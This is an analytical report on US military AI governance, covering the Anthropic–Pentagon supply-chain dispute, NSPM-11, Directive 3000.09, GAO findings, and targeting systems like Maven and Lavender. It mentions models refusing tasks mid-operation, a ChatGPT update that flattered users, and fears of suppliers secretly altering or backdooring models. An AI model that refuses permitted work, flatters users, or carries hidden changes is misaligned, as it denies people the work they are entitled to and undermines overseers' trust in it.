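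The rulings conflict partly because the laws differ. Lin's case depended on whether an "adversary" might "sabotage" or "subvert" a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit. The law before the appeals court has a similar list that ends with "otherwise manipulate". Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026) reprints much of the argument over that word. Judge Gregory Katsas and one colleague took it to cover any control over a system, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought that in a list beginning with sabotage it had to mean something underhand. Frazier (2026) also argues, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicated that it had other threats in mind. The narrower reading seems more natural, because by the majority's definition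 almost any supplier that trains a model to refuse something is manipulating it.

The judges also disagreed about why Hegseth acted. The majority, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), stressed that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety through 2024 and 2025 without suffering for it, and that the dispute began when it rejected a contract term. Lin relied on a memo in which Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Both accounts fit the dates, but the memo counts against the majority's account because it is the Pentagon's own explanation.

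On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

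*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that Pentagon officials were fast-tracking the move and had begun to deploy "military-tuned" frontier models. However, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, according to news reports in the court record.

### Could a restricted model fail in the middle of an operation?

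The Pentagon's best argument is that an army cannot rely on a tool whose maker decides what it will do. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. The majority noted that Claude's restrictions had blocked tasks for government users more than once, and that there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in an operation abroad. Michael added that Anthropic's leaders had told him in a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit, but there would be no time to call during a missile attack.

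Whether a limit could cause such a failure depends on how it works. Anthropic cannot switch off a deployed model, and the government backed away from its earlier claim that the company had a "backdoor". A contract term cannot stop a model from working either, because an officer who ignores the term still gets an answer. The term could make a law-abiding officer hesitate, which is a real drawback, but it would not crash the software. The remaining danger is a refusal that the firm has trained into the model, like those the CDC encountered.

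An "any lawful use" clause does not remove the refusals trained into a model. The government's lawyers more or less conceded this when they argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivery, whatever the contract said. Lin inferred that the company could not have avoided the label by agreeing to the clause.

The military has to trust the supplier, because inspecting a model cannot rule out a hidden refusal and tests may miss a rare one. At the May hearing, covered in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". The government conceded that Claude itself is no riskier than any other black-box model, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage it, although a supplier with strong moral objections to some missions might seem more likely to hide something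 in its model.

The details also make the incidents less alarming. The CDC had been using the public model, not Claude Gov. The overseas dispute began when an Anthropic executive made a comment to a software vendor, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to the disputed use. The fear that a model will refuse in mid-operation is reasonable and justifies testing every supplier's model on realistic missions, but it is a weak reason to ban one supplier.

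### Is AI reliable enough for autonomous weapons?

Anthropic's argument about weapons concerns reliability, with Amodei saying that some uses are beyond what "today's technology can safely and reliably do". Language models sometimes state false things with complete confidence. In an office, a colleague may catch the mistake, but nobody is in a position to do so with an autonomous weapon. Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits came from knowledge of how these particular models fail, not from doubts about the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Katsas took the point seriously, describing models "hallucinating inappropriate targets for lethal military force" as an equally sobering prospect.

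There are good replies to Anthropic's claim about today's technology. The Pentagon can test a model for itself, and it knows more than Anthropic about weapons. The claim will also become outdated as models improve, so it supports a temporary, reviewable limit rather than a permanent ban. And the limit may not affect many weapons yet, since drones often run on small, specialised models rather than models like Anthropic's.

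The surveillance limit rests on a different and, I think, stronger argument. Amodei worried that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". A government may lawfully hold millions of scattered records about its citizens, and for most of history people were protected because no agency had enough analysts to read them all. A language model can read and connect them, and better models would make this problem worse. "Any lawful use" also gives the least protection here, because the concern is that the law has fallen behind.

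*(The first limit concerns harm abroad and the second harm at home, which matters for the question of who should set them.)*

### What rival firms agreed to

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors and that none of them had raised such concerns. xAI had already accepted the "any lawful use" standard for classified work. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break with Anthropic.

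OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes but said that its agreement also protected against mass domestic surveillance. The models would not direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI would keep the models in the cloud, run its own safety software and involve its own security-cleared staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the agreed "safety layer" as "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked in March.

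That judgement came from a competitor at a difficult time. OpenAI's written limit on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's because it follows Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change. But OpenAI's plan gave it some ability to see and block misuse, while Anthropic had no way to check whether its firmer promise was being kept. Which arrangement is the better safeguard depends on whether the Pentagon would ever let a supplier's software stop a mission.

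Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Both companies kept their Pentagon contracts, whereas protests by Google's staff in 2018 had led the company to stop working on a Pentagon project.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

Trump signed the memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026, while both lawsuits were under way. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum that, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), had burdened the military with "ideological mandates" and made it depend on single suppliers.

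The White House's text bars suppliers from being able to disable or degrade a military AI system, to prevent its use, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to ensure this "through contractual clauses or other means".

Going by the evidence in San Francisco, Claude Gov already met the technical part of this test, because Anthropic could not access a deployed model. It is less clear whether a usage policy breaks the rule. The memorandum contains no "any lawful use" clause, but an official could argue that a contractual ban "prevents use". OpenAI's arrangement might be harder to reconcile with the rule than Anthropic's, because a firm that runs safety software that can block a request arguably has the capability that Trump ordered agencies to eliminate.

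Section 3 of the memorandum requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. The rule also covers subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, for example for urgent operations or testing, and must report each one to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not define a pattern of conduct or specify how many refusals make one. This vagueness can discourage firms that want to keep their contracts from raising objections that a precise rule would have permitted.

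The memorandum also requires that AI systems be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Critics of autonomous weapons can cite this requirement, because Anthropic's claim about Claude amounted to saying it would fail this test, but officials now judge whether a system passes. They had 120 days to submit standard testing methods, which were to be published only "where appropriate".

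The memorandum forbids agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for following this rule. EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that this "pays lip service" to civil liberties. The wording does repeat duties that agencies already had, and it doesn't restrict surveillance that is lawful only because Congress never considered it.

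### Who should set the limits

The case for letting the executive set the limits on military use of AI is that commanders know the mission, and that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, argues that a firm embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations". The case is persuasive for decisions in battle, but much less so for domestic surveillance, where the executive would be deciding how closely to watch the people who are supposed to hold it to account.

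Firms know best how their models fail, and refusing to sell a product for a use it cannot handle is ordinary good practice. But the limits they set on military use are fragile. Google reversed its own, and when Anthropic held to its limits, work went to rivals that accepted broader terms. If only one supplier keeps a limit, the army may simply do the same thing with another supplier's model. Letting a handful of executives decide which wars or weapons deserve good software is also uncomfortable, even for people who like their present choices.

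Courts can decide whether officials followed the law. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, sees the August ruling as a warning to officials who make flimsy security allegations against businesses. But neither court was deciding whether Claude is fit to control a weapon, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its AI vendors. Even if Anthropic won every remaining appeal, the Pentagon could still buy only from firms that accept its clause.

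Unlike the others, a legislature can bind the army and all of its suppliers at once, and its rules can outlast a change of president. Congress could require human approval for certain attacks, or restrict the use of AI to search records about Americans, and those rules would define what "lawful" means in every contract. A legislature is slow and may know little about classified systems, but it is the best place to set lasting limits, and firms should be required to tell it what their models cannot do.

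So far the pressure in Congress has come from individual members. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings after Trump signed NSPM-11, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. A statute would also fill a gap in the memorandum. The last section states that the document creates no right enforceable against the government, so an American who suspected that an agency had broken the rule on surveillance could not sue under the memorandum.

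## Secrecy, testing and exemption from civilian rules

A legislature that limits military AI needs a way to check whether the army complies. With commercial AI, much of the information about whether companies comply comes from outsiders. Secrecy keeps most outsiders away from military programmes, so the public has to rely on the army's own inspectors and the few outsiders it admits.

### The checks on a commercial model

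In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that made it flatter users and praise bad ideas. OpenAI had tested the update and approved it. Users posted examples online, reporters wrote about them, and the company withdrew the update within days.

Government institutes and independent researchers also test some commercial models, but they need the firm's agreement to test a model before release. Lawsuits can also force changes. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT sued OpenAI, and the company introduced parental controls the next month.

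| Check | Commercial model | Military system |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Product, privacy and AI laws apply | Many of these laws exempt defence; the law of war applies |
| Outside evaluators | Anyone with an account can probe it | Only people with clearance, whom the army chooses |
| Customers | Can complain in public or leave | Troops report faults to their superiors |
| Lawsuits | Injured people can sue and demand documents | Immunity and secrecy rules block most cases |
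| Press | Reporters can try the product themselves | Reporters depend on leaks and official releases |

Secrecy prevents outside evaluation and most press coverage. It also weakens user feedback, because a sergeant who finds a fault in a classified system cannot post about it online.

Lawsuits over military equipment often fail even when nothing about the equipment is secret, because the government approved the design. In 1983 a US Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers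 that only the supplier knew about. An AI firm might find this defence harder to use, since no government specifies in much detail how a frontier model should behave.

An army that adopts a commercial model unchanged benefits from some of the outside checks that come with civilian use. The millions of people who use Gemini find faults that also matter on GenAI.mil. But civilians seldom use chatbots for military tasks such as planning air strikes, so they are less likely to find faults specific to those tasks. The public also cannot test a special version like Claude Gov. Outside checks are therefore weakest for models that an army builds itself or adapts heavily.

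### Exemptions in European law

The European Union's AI Act (2024) bans some uses of AI and sets rules on testing, record-keeping and human oversight for uses it classes as high-risk. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers both modified and unmodified systems, and applies to private contractors as well as armies.

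The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, as the Act's preamble explains. If a police force borrows software that an army uses to track people, the Act applies to the police. If a firm sells the same image-recognition system to armies and airports, the firm must comply with the Act, but the armies' use of the system is exempt. The preamble gives two reasons for the exemption: the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law is a better framework for regulating AI that helps to apply lethal force.

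The military exemption in the EU AI Act refers to AI systems, and the Act has separate rules for makers of general-purpose models. Makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A firm that sells a frontier model in Europe therefore seems to have these duties even if an army is among its customers. The duties would not apply to a model that a state trained for its own forces and never put on the market, but few states could build one.

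The Council of Europe, a human rights body with 46 member states, opened its convention on AI for signature in 2024. Article 3 excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the treaty. A state also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, on the understanding that it still follows international law, including human rights law, and respects democratic institutions. This condition applies to an intelligence agency's surveillance software but not to an army's drones, although it mostly repeats duties that these states already had.

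An army exempt from civilian rules still has to obey the law of war. That law mainly governs how people fight, for example by requiring them to distinguish soldiers from civilians. It doesn't require anyone to keep technical files on a model or report near misses to a regulator. The exemptions remove duties like these, and each state decides whether to replace them.

### The White House accord

The nearest American counterpart to these rules is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so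 the auditors may have to start before they know exactly what to measure.

As reported, these commitments bind the companies but not the agencies that buy from them, so the government has asked private firms to accept outside scrutiny that it has not accepted for its own use of their models. An auditor could examine how a firm trains and tests a model that it later sells to the Pentagon. After delivery, the auditor would know no more than the firm does about how the model is used, and Anthropic, for example, cannot see what the Pentagon does with Claude Gov. Auditing military use would therefore require the Pentagon's own records.

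Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, gave officials 90 days to write a policy on governing AI in national security systems. According to the White House text, the policy should be as consistent as possible with the rules for civilian agencies, "to the extent appropriate". It could narrow the gap between the two sets of rules considerably or hardly at all, depending on who decides what is appropriate.

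### How armies check their own systems

Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the addition, but Pentagon policy requires a legal review of new weapons. States rarely publish the results of these reviews.

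These reviews suit simple weapons better than AI. A lawyer who reviews a new bullet can find out what it does to a body. A targeting model's legality may depend on how often and in what terrain it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, and on how carefully its operators check its output, so the lawyer needs good test data. It is also unclear whether software that only recommends targets is a "weapon", and a state that thinks it isn't may skip the review.

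Operational testing can supply the data. Ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions as close to war as the testers can make them, ideally with another team trying to defeat it. Commercial developers may also hire people to attack their models, but they seldom have to show that a product works in a sandstorm while an enemy jams its signals.

Once a system is in use, commanders are responsible for what their troops do with it. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, point out that NSPM-11 places accountability in this chain of command instead of with outside regulators. This makes it clear who is responsible for a bad strike, which is often hard to establish when a commercial product does harm. But this accountability applies mostly after the harm is done, and a commander can't fairly be held responsible for a flaw that neither the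 maker nor the testers found.

Inspectors and legislators can examine secret programmes. The Pentagon has an inspector general, and Congress has the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose auditors can hold security clearances. Their access still takes some negotiation, and the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (2025) recommended that officials agree on procedures with the GAO for requests that involve highly sensitive information.

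Auditors also cannot make the Pentagon act. According to Legis1's summary of a July 2026 GAO letter, the office had 1,567 open recommendations to the department, including 53 that it considered a priority. The Pentagon had carried out 17 of the 79 priority recommendations from the previous annual letter. Legislators have more power because they can write a rule into law or refuse to fund a programme, but they have to know about a problem first.

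### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Its standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It sets conditions for developing and using autonomous weapons but, as Breaking Defense reported when the revision came out, does not prohibit any particular weapon.

A new autonomous weapon normally has to pass two reviews by senior officials. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development begins. They must approve it again before troops get it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. Between the two reviews, testers have to show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy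 who adapts, and that it stays within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or request input from an operator. A weapon whose behaviour changes, for instance because it has learned from new data, has to be tested again.

Several kinds of system are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and human-supervised defences that protect bases or ships from sudden missile attacks. The deputy secretary of defense may also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, for an urgent military need.

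The directive covers autonomy, not AI as such. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quotes an official as saying that "not all autonomous weapon systems will incorporate AI-enabled capabilities". A radar-hunting drone with 1990s software can therefore need approval from three senior officials, while a language model that ranks targets for an officer may not need any of those approvals. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI.

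Outsiders cannot tell how demanding the senior review is in practice, or whether it has ever stopped a bad design. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons the process applies to.

NSPM-11 ordered the directive updated within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and reviewed every year after that. The update was still pending when Just Security wrote about it in late July, and no new version appears to have come out by early December. The Pentagon published the 2012 and 2023 versions, so officials probably have not finished the update. But the memorandum also called for a classified annex, and some changes to policy on military AI may never become public.

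There is a reasonable case for reviewing the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive every year, which CSIS describes as the directive's first fixed review schedule. CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that, before the 2023 revision, the directive still gave duties to an under secretary whose post no longer existed. AI models change much faster than job titles, so rules about them could become outdated sooner. But frequent reviews also give officials who dislike a safeguard more chances to remove it.

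A week after Trump signed the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth about the dangers of a rushed update. He worried about civilian deaths, friendly fire and losing access to bases abroad. An enemy could trick a badly tested weapon into killing people in an allied country, which might then close its bases or airspace to US forces. If Gallego is right, even a commander who cares only about winning has a reason to keep strict tests.

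### The GAO study of October 2026

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 14 October, is the best public evidence on how the Pentagon follows its own guidance. GAO auditors surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, Navy and Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks in several steps with little supervision.

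The auditors compared the projects with a 2021 memo's six "responsible AI" tenets, which cover areas such as oversight, testing and monitoring. The tenets are guidance rather than binding rules, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the study, described them to NPR as "a memo".

| Finding | Number out of ten |
|---|---|
| Projects whose teams had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| Projects with no requirements that matched the tenets | 4 |
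| Projects whose officials did not know if continuous monitoring would follow deployment | 3 |
| Organisations that had set up an oversight body in guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| Jobs filled in the Pentagon's central Responsible AI Division | 3 |

The six projects with identified risks may be the better-run ones, since their teams at least looked for risks. The other four may involve simple, safe tools, or their teams may not have looked hard. The more troubling finding about the projects is that four lacked matching requirements, because engineers usually build and test what requirements specify. However, Czyz said some projects were at an early stage, so the teams may still add requirements.

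The Pentagon authorised the ten central jobs, including one for an AI ethicist, in 2023. The services have their own staff to check military AI, but the division was supposed to help the rest of the department. In February 2026, officials thought the vacancies were unlikely to be filled during a reorganisation. Two months later, 29 of the 64 tasks in the AI office's responsible-AI plan were unfinished, according to the office's records.

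A council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon told the auditors that during that time they had run into problems that working together could have helped solve. The AI office said the council had not met because of other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI.

Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) highlights two answers about secrecy. A Marine Corps official wrote that the Pentagon's responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems. Staff on the most secret projects may therefore have the least help. An Air Force official complained that suppliers did not reveal enough about the data and algorithms behind their models. Publishing military information would not have helped in that case, because the suppliers were withholding the information.

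The survey is too small to support conclusions about the whole department. Officials counted 378 AI projects in February 2026, and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that they thought the true number was higher. The survey therefore covered less than 3 percent of the department's AI projects. The organisations also supplied the answers themselves.

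The auditors ran the survey between June and August 2025, before Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, so it cannot show how his push for speed affected safety work. Some of the neglect predates him, since the council had stopped meeting before he took office.

The Pentagon accepted the study's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. It had carried out neither by 22 October, but eight days is too short a time to draw any conclusion.

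### The testing office and the 2027 defence bill

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that the people who build a weapon would not be the only ones to judge it. The office oversees tests of major weapons and reports to Congress and the defense secretary. In May 2025 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered it to cut its staff from 94 to roughly 45, arguing that the office duplicated work done elsewhere in the department. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

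*(The budget cut is a request, and Congress can refuse it. The staff cut was an order.)*

With a smaller central office, fewer people without a stake in a weapon may see its test results, although testing can continue because the armed services run most of their own tests. AI probably makes this risk worse, because testers have to try a model in many situations before they learn much about it, and they may have to start again whenever the supplier sends a new version. The Pentagon wants new commercial models within 30 days of release.

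In June the Senate Armed Services Committee took nearly the opposite approach in its draft of the 2027 defence bill. It would make the testing office responsible for ensuring that AI weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The bill would also require:

- a way for operators to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
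- a central store of information on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses

The records could matter most in practice. After a bad strike, they would let investigators find out whether the model had picked the wrong target or a human had ignored a good recommendation. Records of near misses would help testers learn from failures that killed nobody, as civil aviation has long done. These records might be useful without being public, as long as people outside the programme could read them.

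The draft would also write the directive's review process into law. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that does not come from a statute, so it could not waive the reviews if the draft became law. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee's Republican majority accepted the text, most of which came from a Democratic bill. The committee was not trying to stop autonomous weapons, and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

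The controls proposed in Congress would also cover some software that only advises. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says the Pentagon used many AI decision-support systems to plan strikes in the war with Iran. He says the proposal would require governance for those systems too. This would address one of the largest gaps in Directive 3000.09.

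None of this was law at the start of December 2026. On 3 December, Congress was still deciding what to put in the defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). The House and Senate have to agree on one text before the bill can pass, so the AI provisions could still change or be dropped.

The Pentagon is preparing to act without new legislation where it can. Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command needs approval from Congress, as Vincent reported. But the officials setting it up wrote in a 30 November memo that if Congress passes no legislation, he "can delegate available authorities as necessary". They plan to have the command partly operating by October 2027.

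### The case for military secrecy

Militaries can run very strict safety programmes in secret. In 1963 the submarine USS *Thresher* sank off Massachusetts with 129 people on board. The US Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a programme in which inspectors demand written proof that every part that keeps out the sea meets its standard. The Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since, even though much about these vessels is classified. Few AI companies have accepted safety requirements as demanding as these.

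SUBSAFE would be hard to copy for AI because nobody can check a neural network for flaws as dependably as an inspector can X-ray a weld. The incentives may also differ. A faulty submarine kills its own crew, whereas a faulty targeting model may mostly kill foreign civilians, whose families have little influence over the military responsible. Militaries have good reason to be careful with systems that could hurt their own troops, so outside checks matter more for other systems.

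Armies probably also guard their models better than most firms do. They keep the most sensitive systems on networks with no connection to the internet and vet the people who use them. NSPM-11 directs intelligence and defence agencies to help AI companies with staff vetting, threat intelligence and security research that "the private sector cannot undertake alone". Still, a junior member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard posted hundreds of classified documents in an online chat group before his arrest in 2023.

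Some secrecy makes military AI safer to use. If the Pentagon announced that its software often failed to recognise tanks under a certain kind of netting, enemies could use that netting to hide their tanks. An enemy who knew what made the software mistake a school bus for a missile launcher could do much worse, by provoking a strike on a school bus. Commercial firms face a milder version of this problem, and researchers often give them time to fix a security hole before publishing it. A weapon may stay in service for decades, so disclosure of its flaws could be delayed for a very long time.

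Confidentiality can also make people more honest. After a serious crash, the US Air Force usually runs two investigations. Witnesses in the safety investigation can admit mistakes because the Air Force keeps their statements confidential and does not use them to punish anyone. A separate accident investigation produces a public report. An AI programme could do the same, with a protected inquiry into what went wrong and a public account that leaves out anything an enemy could use.

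These arguments justify hiding particular flaws and methods, but officials classify much more. A Pentagon memo calls outdated classification procedures a "dysfunction" that endangers the department's mission, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). The Pentagon could publish how many weapons its senior reviewers approve, reject or exempt each year under Directive 3000.09 without telling an enemy how to defeat any of them.

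## AI that selects targets and autonomous weapons

Most of the AI that now helps armies kill people is software for choosing targets, and a human still orders the attack. Much of how this software works is secret, but journalists, researchers and the makers have described the American Maven Smart System and Israel's Lavender in some detail.

### From sensor to strike

Suppose that an army is looking for a truck that carries missiles. With a decision-support system, the search might go like this:

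1. Drones, satellites, radars and radio receivers collect data about the area.
2. Software puts all the data on one map, so that a photograph and a radio signal from the same place appear together. Engineers call this fusion.
3. A model trained on pictures of military vehicles gives each object a score for how closely it resembles a missile truck.
4. The system recommends the objects with the highest scores as targets and suggests which aircraft or guns could hit them.
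5. An officer reviews the recommendation, sometimes with a lawyer, and a commander approves or rejects it.
6. A crew attacks, and the sensors record the damage.

Mistakes can pass from one step to the next. If an old database wrongly lists a building as a barracks, the map will show a barracks, and an officer who checks only the map will not catch the error.

The Maven Smart System supports the whole targeting process. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the US command for the Middle East supplied it with data from 179 sources in 2024. Vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in live video. The user picks a target, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and can order the attack from the same screen. Officers used to need eight or nine separate systems to do this. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first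 ran Project Maven, said that analysts once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studied an Army corps that used Maven in exercises. About 20 people performed as well as an Iraq war targeting team of more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. According to Tom's Hardware, the head of the agency that produced Maven's vision models said in March 2026 that the system could generate 1,000 recommendations an hour.

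There is much less public evidence about accuracy. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS describes dramatic improvements since 2024 but gives no newer accuracy rate. It also says Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", although nearly all its evidence is about speed.

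Since late 2024 Maven has also included a language model, at first Anthropic's Claude. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Accounts differ on what the model does. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not create targets directly. According to Air Force Times, it ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. Even a ranking can influence who dies, because officers short of time will probably start at the top of the list.

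Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates 80,000 about a year later, based on its maker Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make it a permanent programme with its own line in the budget.

### Lavender

Unlike Maven, which mostly looks for objects, Lavender reportedly looked for people. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, that the Israeli army had used AI to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. The sources were unnamed intelligence officers.

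According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many traits they shared with known militants. The resulting list had as many as 37,000 people on it at one point, according to Fortune (2024). The training data included some civil defence workers, so the model may have learned to treat the habits of rescue crews as signs of militancy. Longreads (2024) quotes Abraham's report that one officer spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. The army reportedly knew that about 10 percent of Lavender's results were wrong.

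Israel rejects this account. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) replied that it strikes only military targets and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the IDF as saying that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". In the same reply, which The Washington Times (2024) also quoted, the IDF denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one, and said that its analysts must check every target independently.

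Both sides agree that analysts in the Israeli army use software that combines intelligence about individuals. They disagree about whether the software makes predictions and how carefully anyone checks them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, finds that the army seems to have used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully verify the reports unless the army opens its systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that Israeli forces use in Gaza and found that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

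### How an accurate model can produce a bad list

In a hypothetical region of 1,000,000 people, 1 percent are combatants. An army uses a classifier, a model that sorts people into groups. It correctly flags 90 percent of the combatants and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else.

| | Combatants | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |
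| All | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

This classifier sorts about 95 percent of people correctly, but only 9,000 of the 58,500 people it flags, or about 15 percent, are combatants. Noncombatants outnumber combatants 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones. For half of the flagged people to be combatants, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only about 0.9 percent of noncombatants.

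The example is invented, but the 1 percent is plausible. Common estimates put Hamas's strength before the war at around 30,000 fighters, which is between 1 and 2 percent of Gaza's population. Lavender's reported error rate probably means that one in ten people on the list did not belong there, which is a different measure from the 5 percent in the table. On a list of 37,000, that would be 3,700 people. An army can make the list more reliable by accepting only the highest scores, but the list will be shorter, so commanders who want more targets have a reason to accept lower scores.

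The problem is worst when software searches a whole population for a few fighters, and milder when it looks for vehicles near a front line, because many of the vehicles there are military.

Banks face the same arithmetic when they look for card fraud, which is also rare. But if a bank blocks a card by mistake, the customer can phone and have it unblocked. People on a target list usually don't know they are on it, and they have no one to appeal to.

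### Why a short human review may not help

In the example, suppose that all the combatants are men and that half of the people flagged by mistake are women or girls. A reviewer who checks only each person's sex would remove 24,750 names, but 73 percent of the 33,750 people left would still not be combatants.

A useful review needs evidence that the model did not have. Suppose the army has a second source that is as accurate as the classifier but makes its mistakes independently. If the army keeps only the people both sources flag, 8,100 combatants and 2,475 others remain, and the share of combatants among those flagged rises from 15 percent to 77 percent. But a reviewer who looks at the same phone records as the model will tend to make the same mistakes.

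Good evidence takes time to find. One person working full time could review all 58,500 names in about eight weeks at 20 seconds each, but would need about 14 years at half an hour each.

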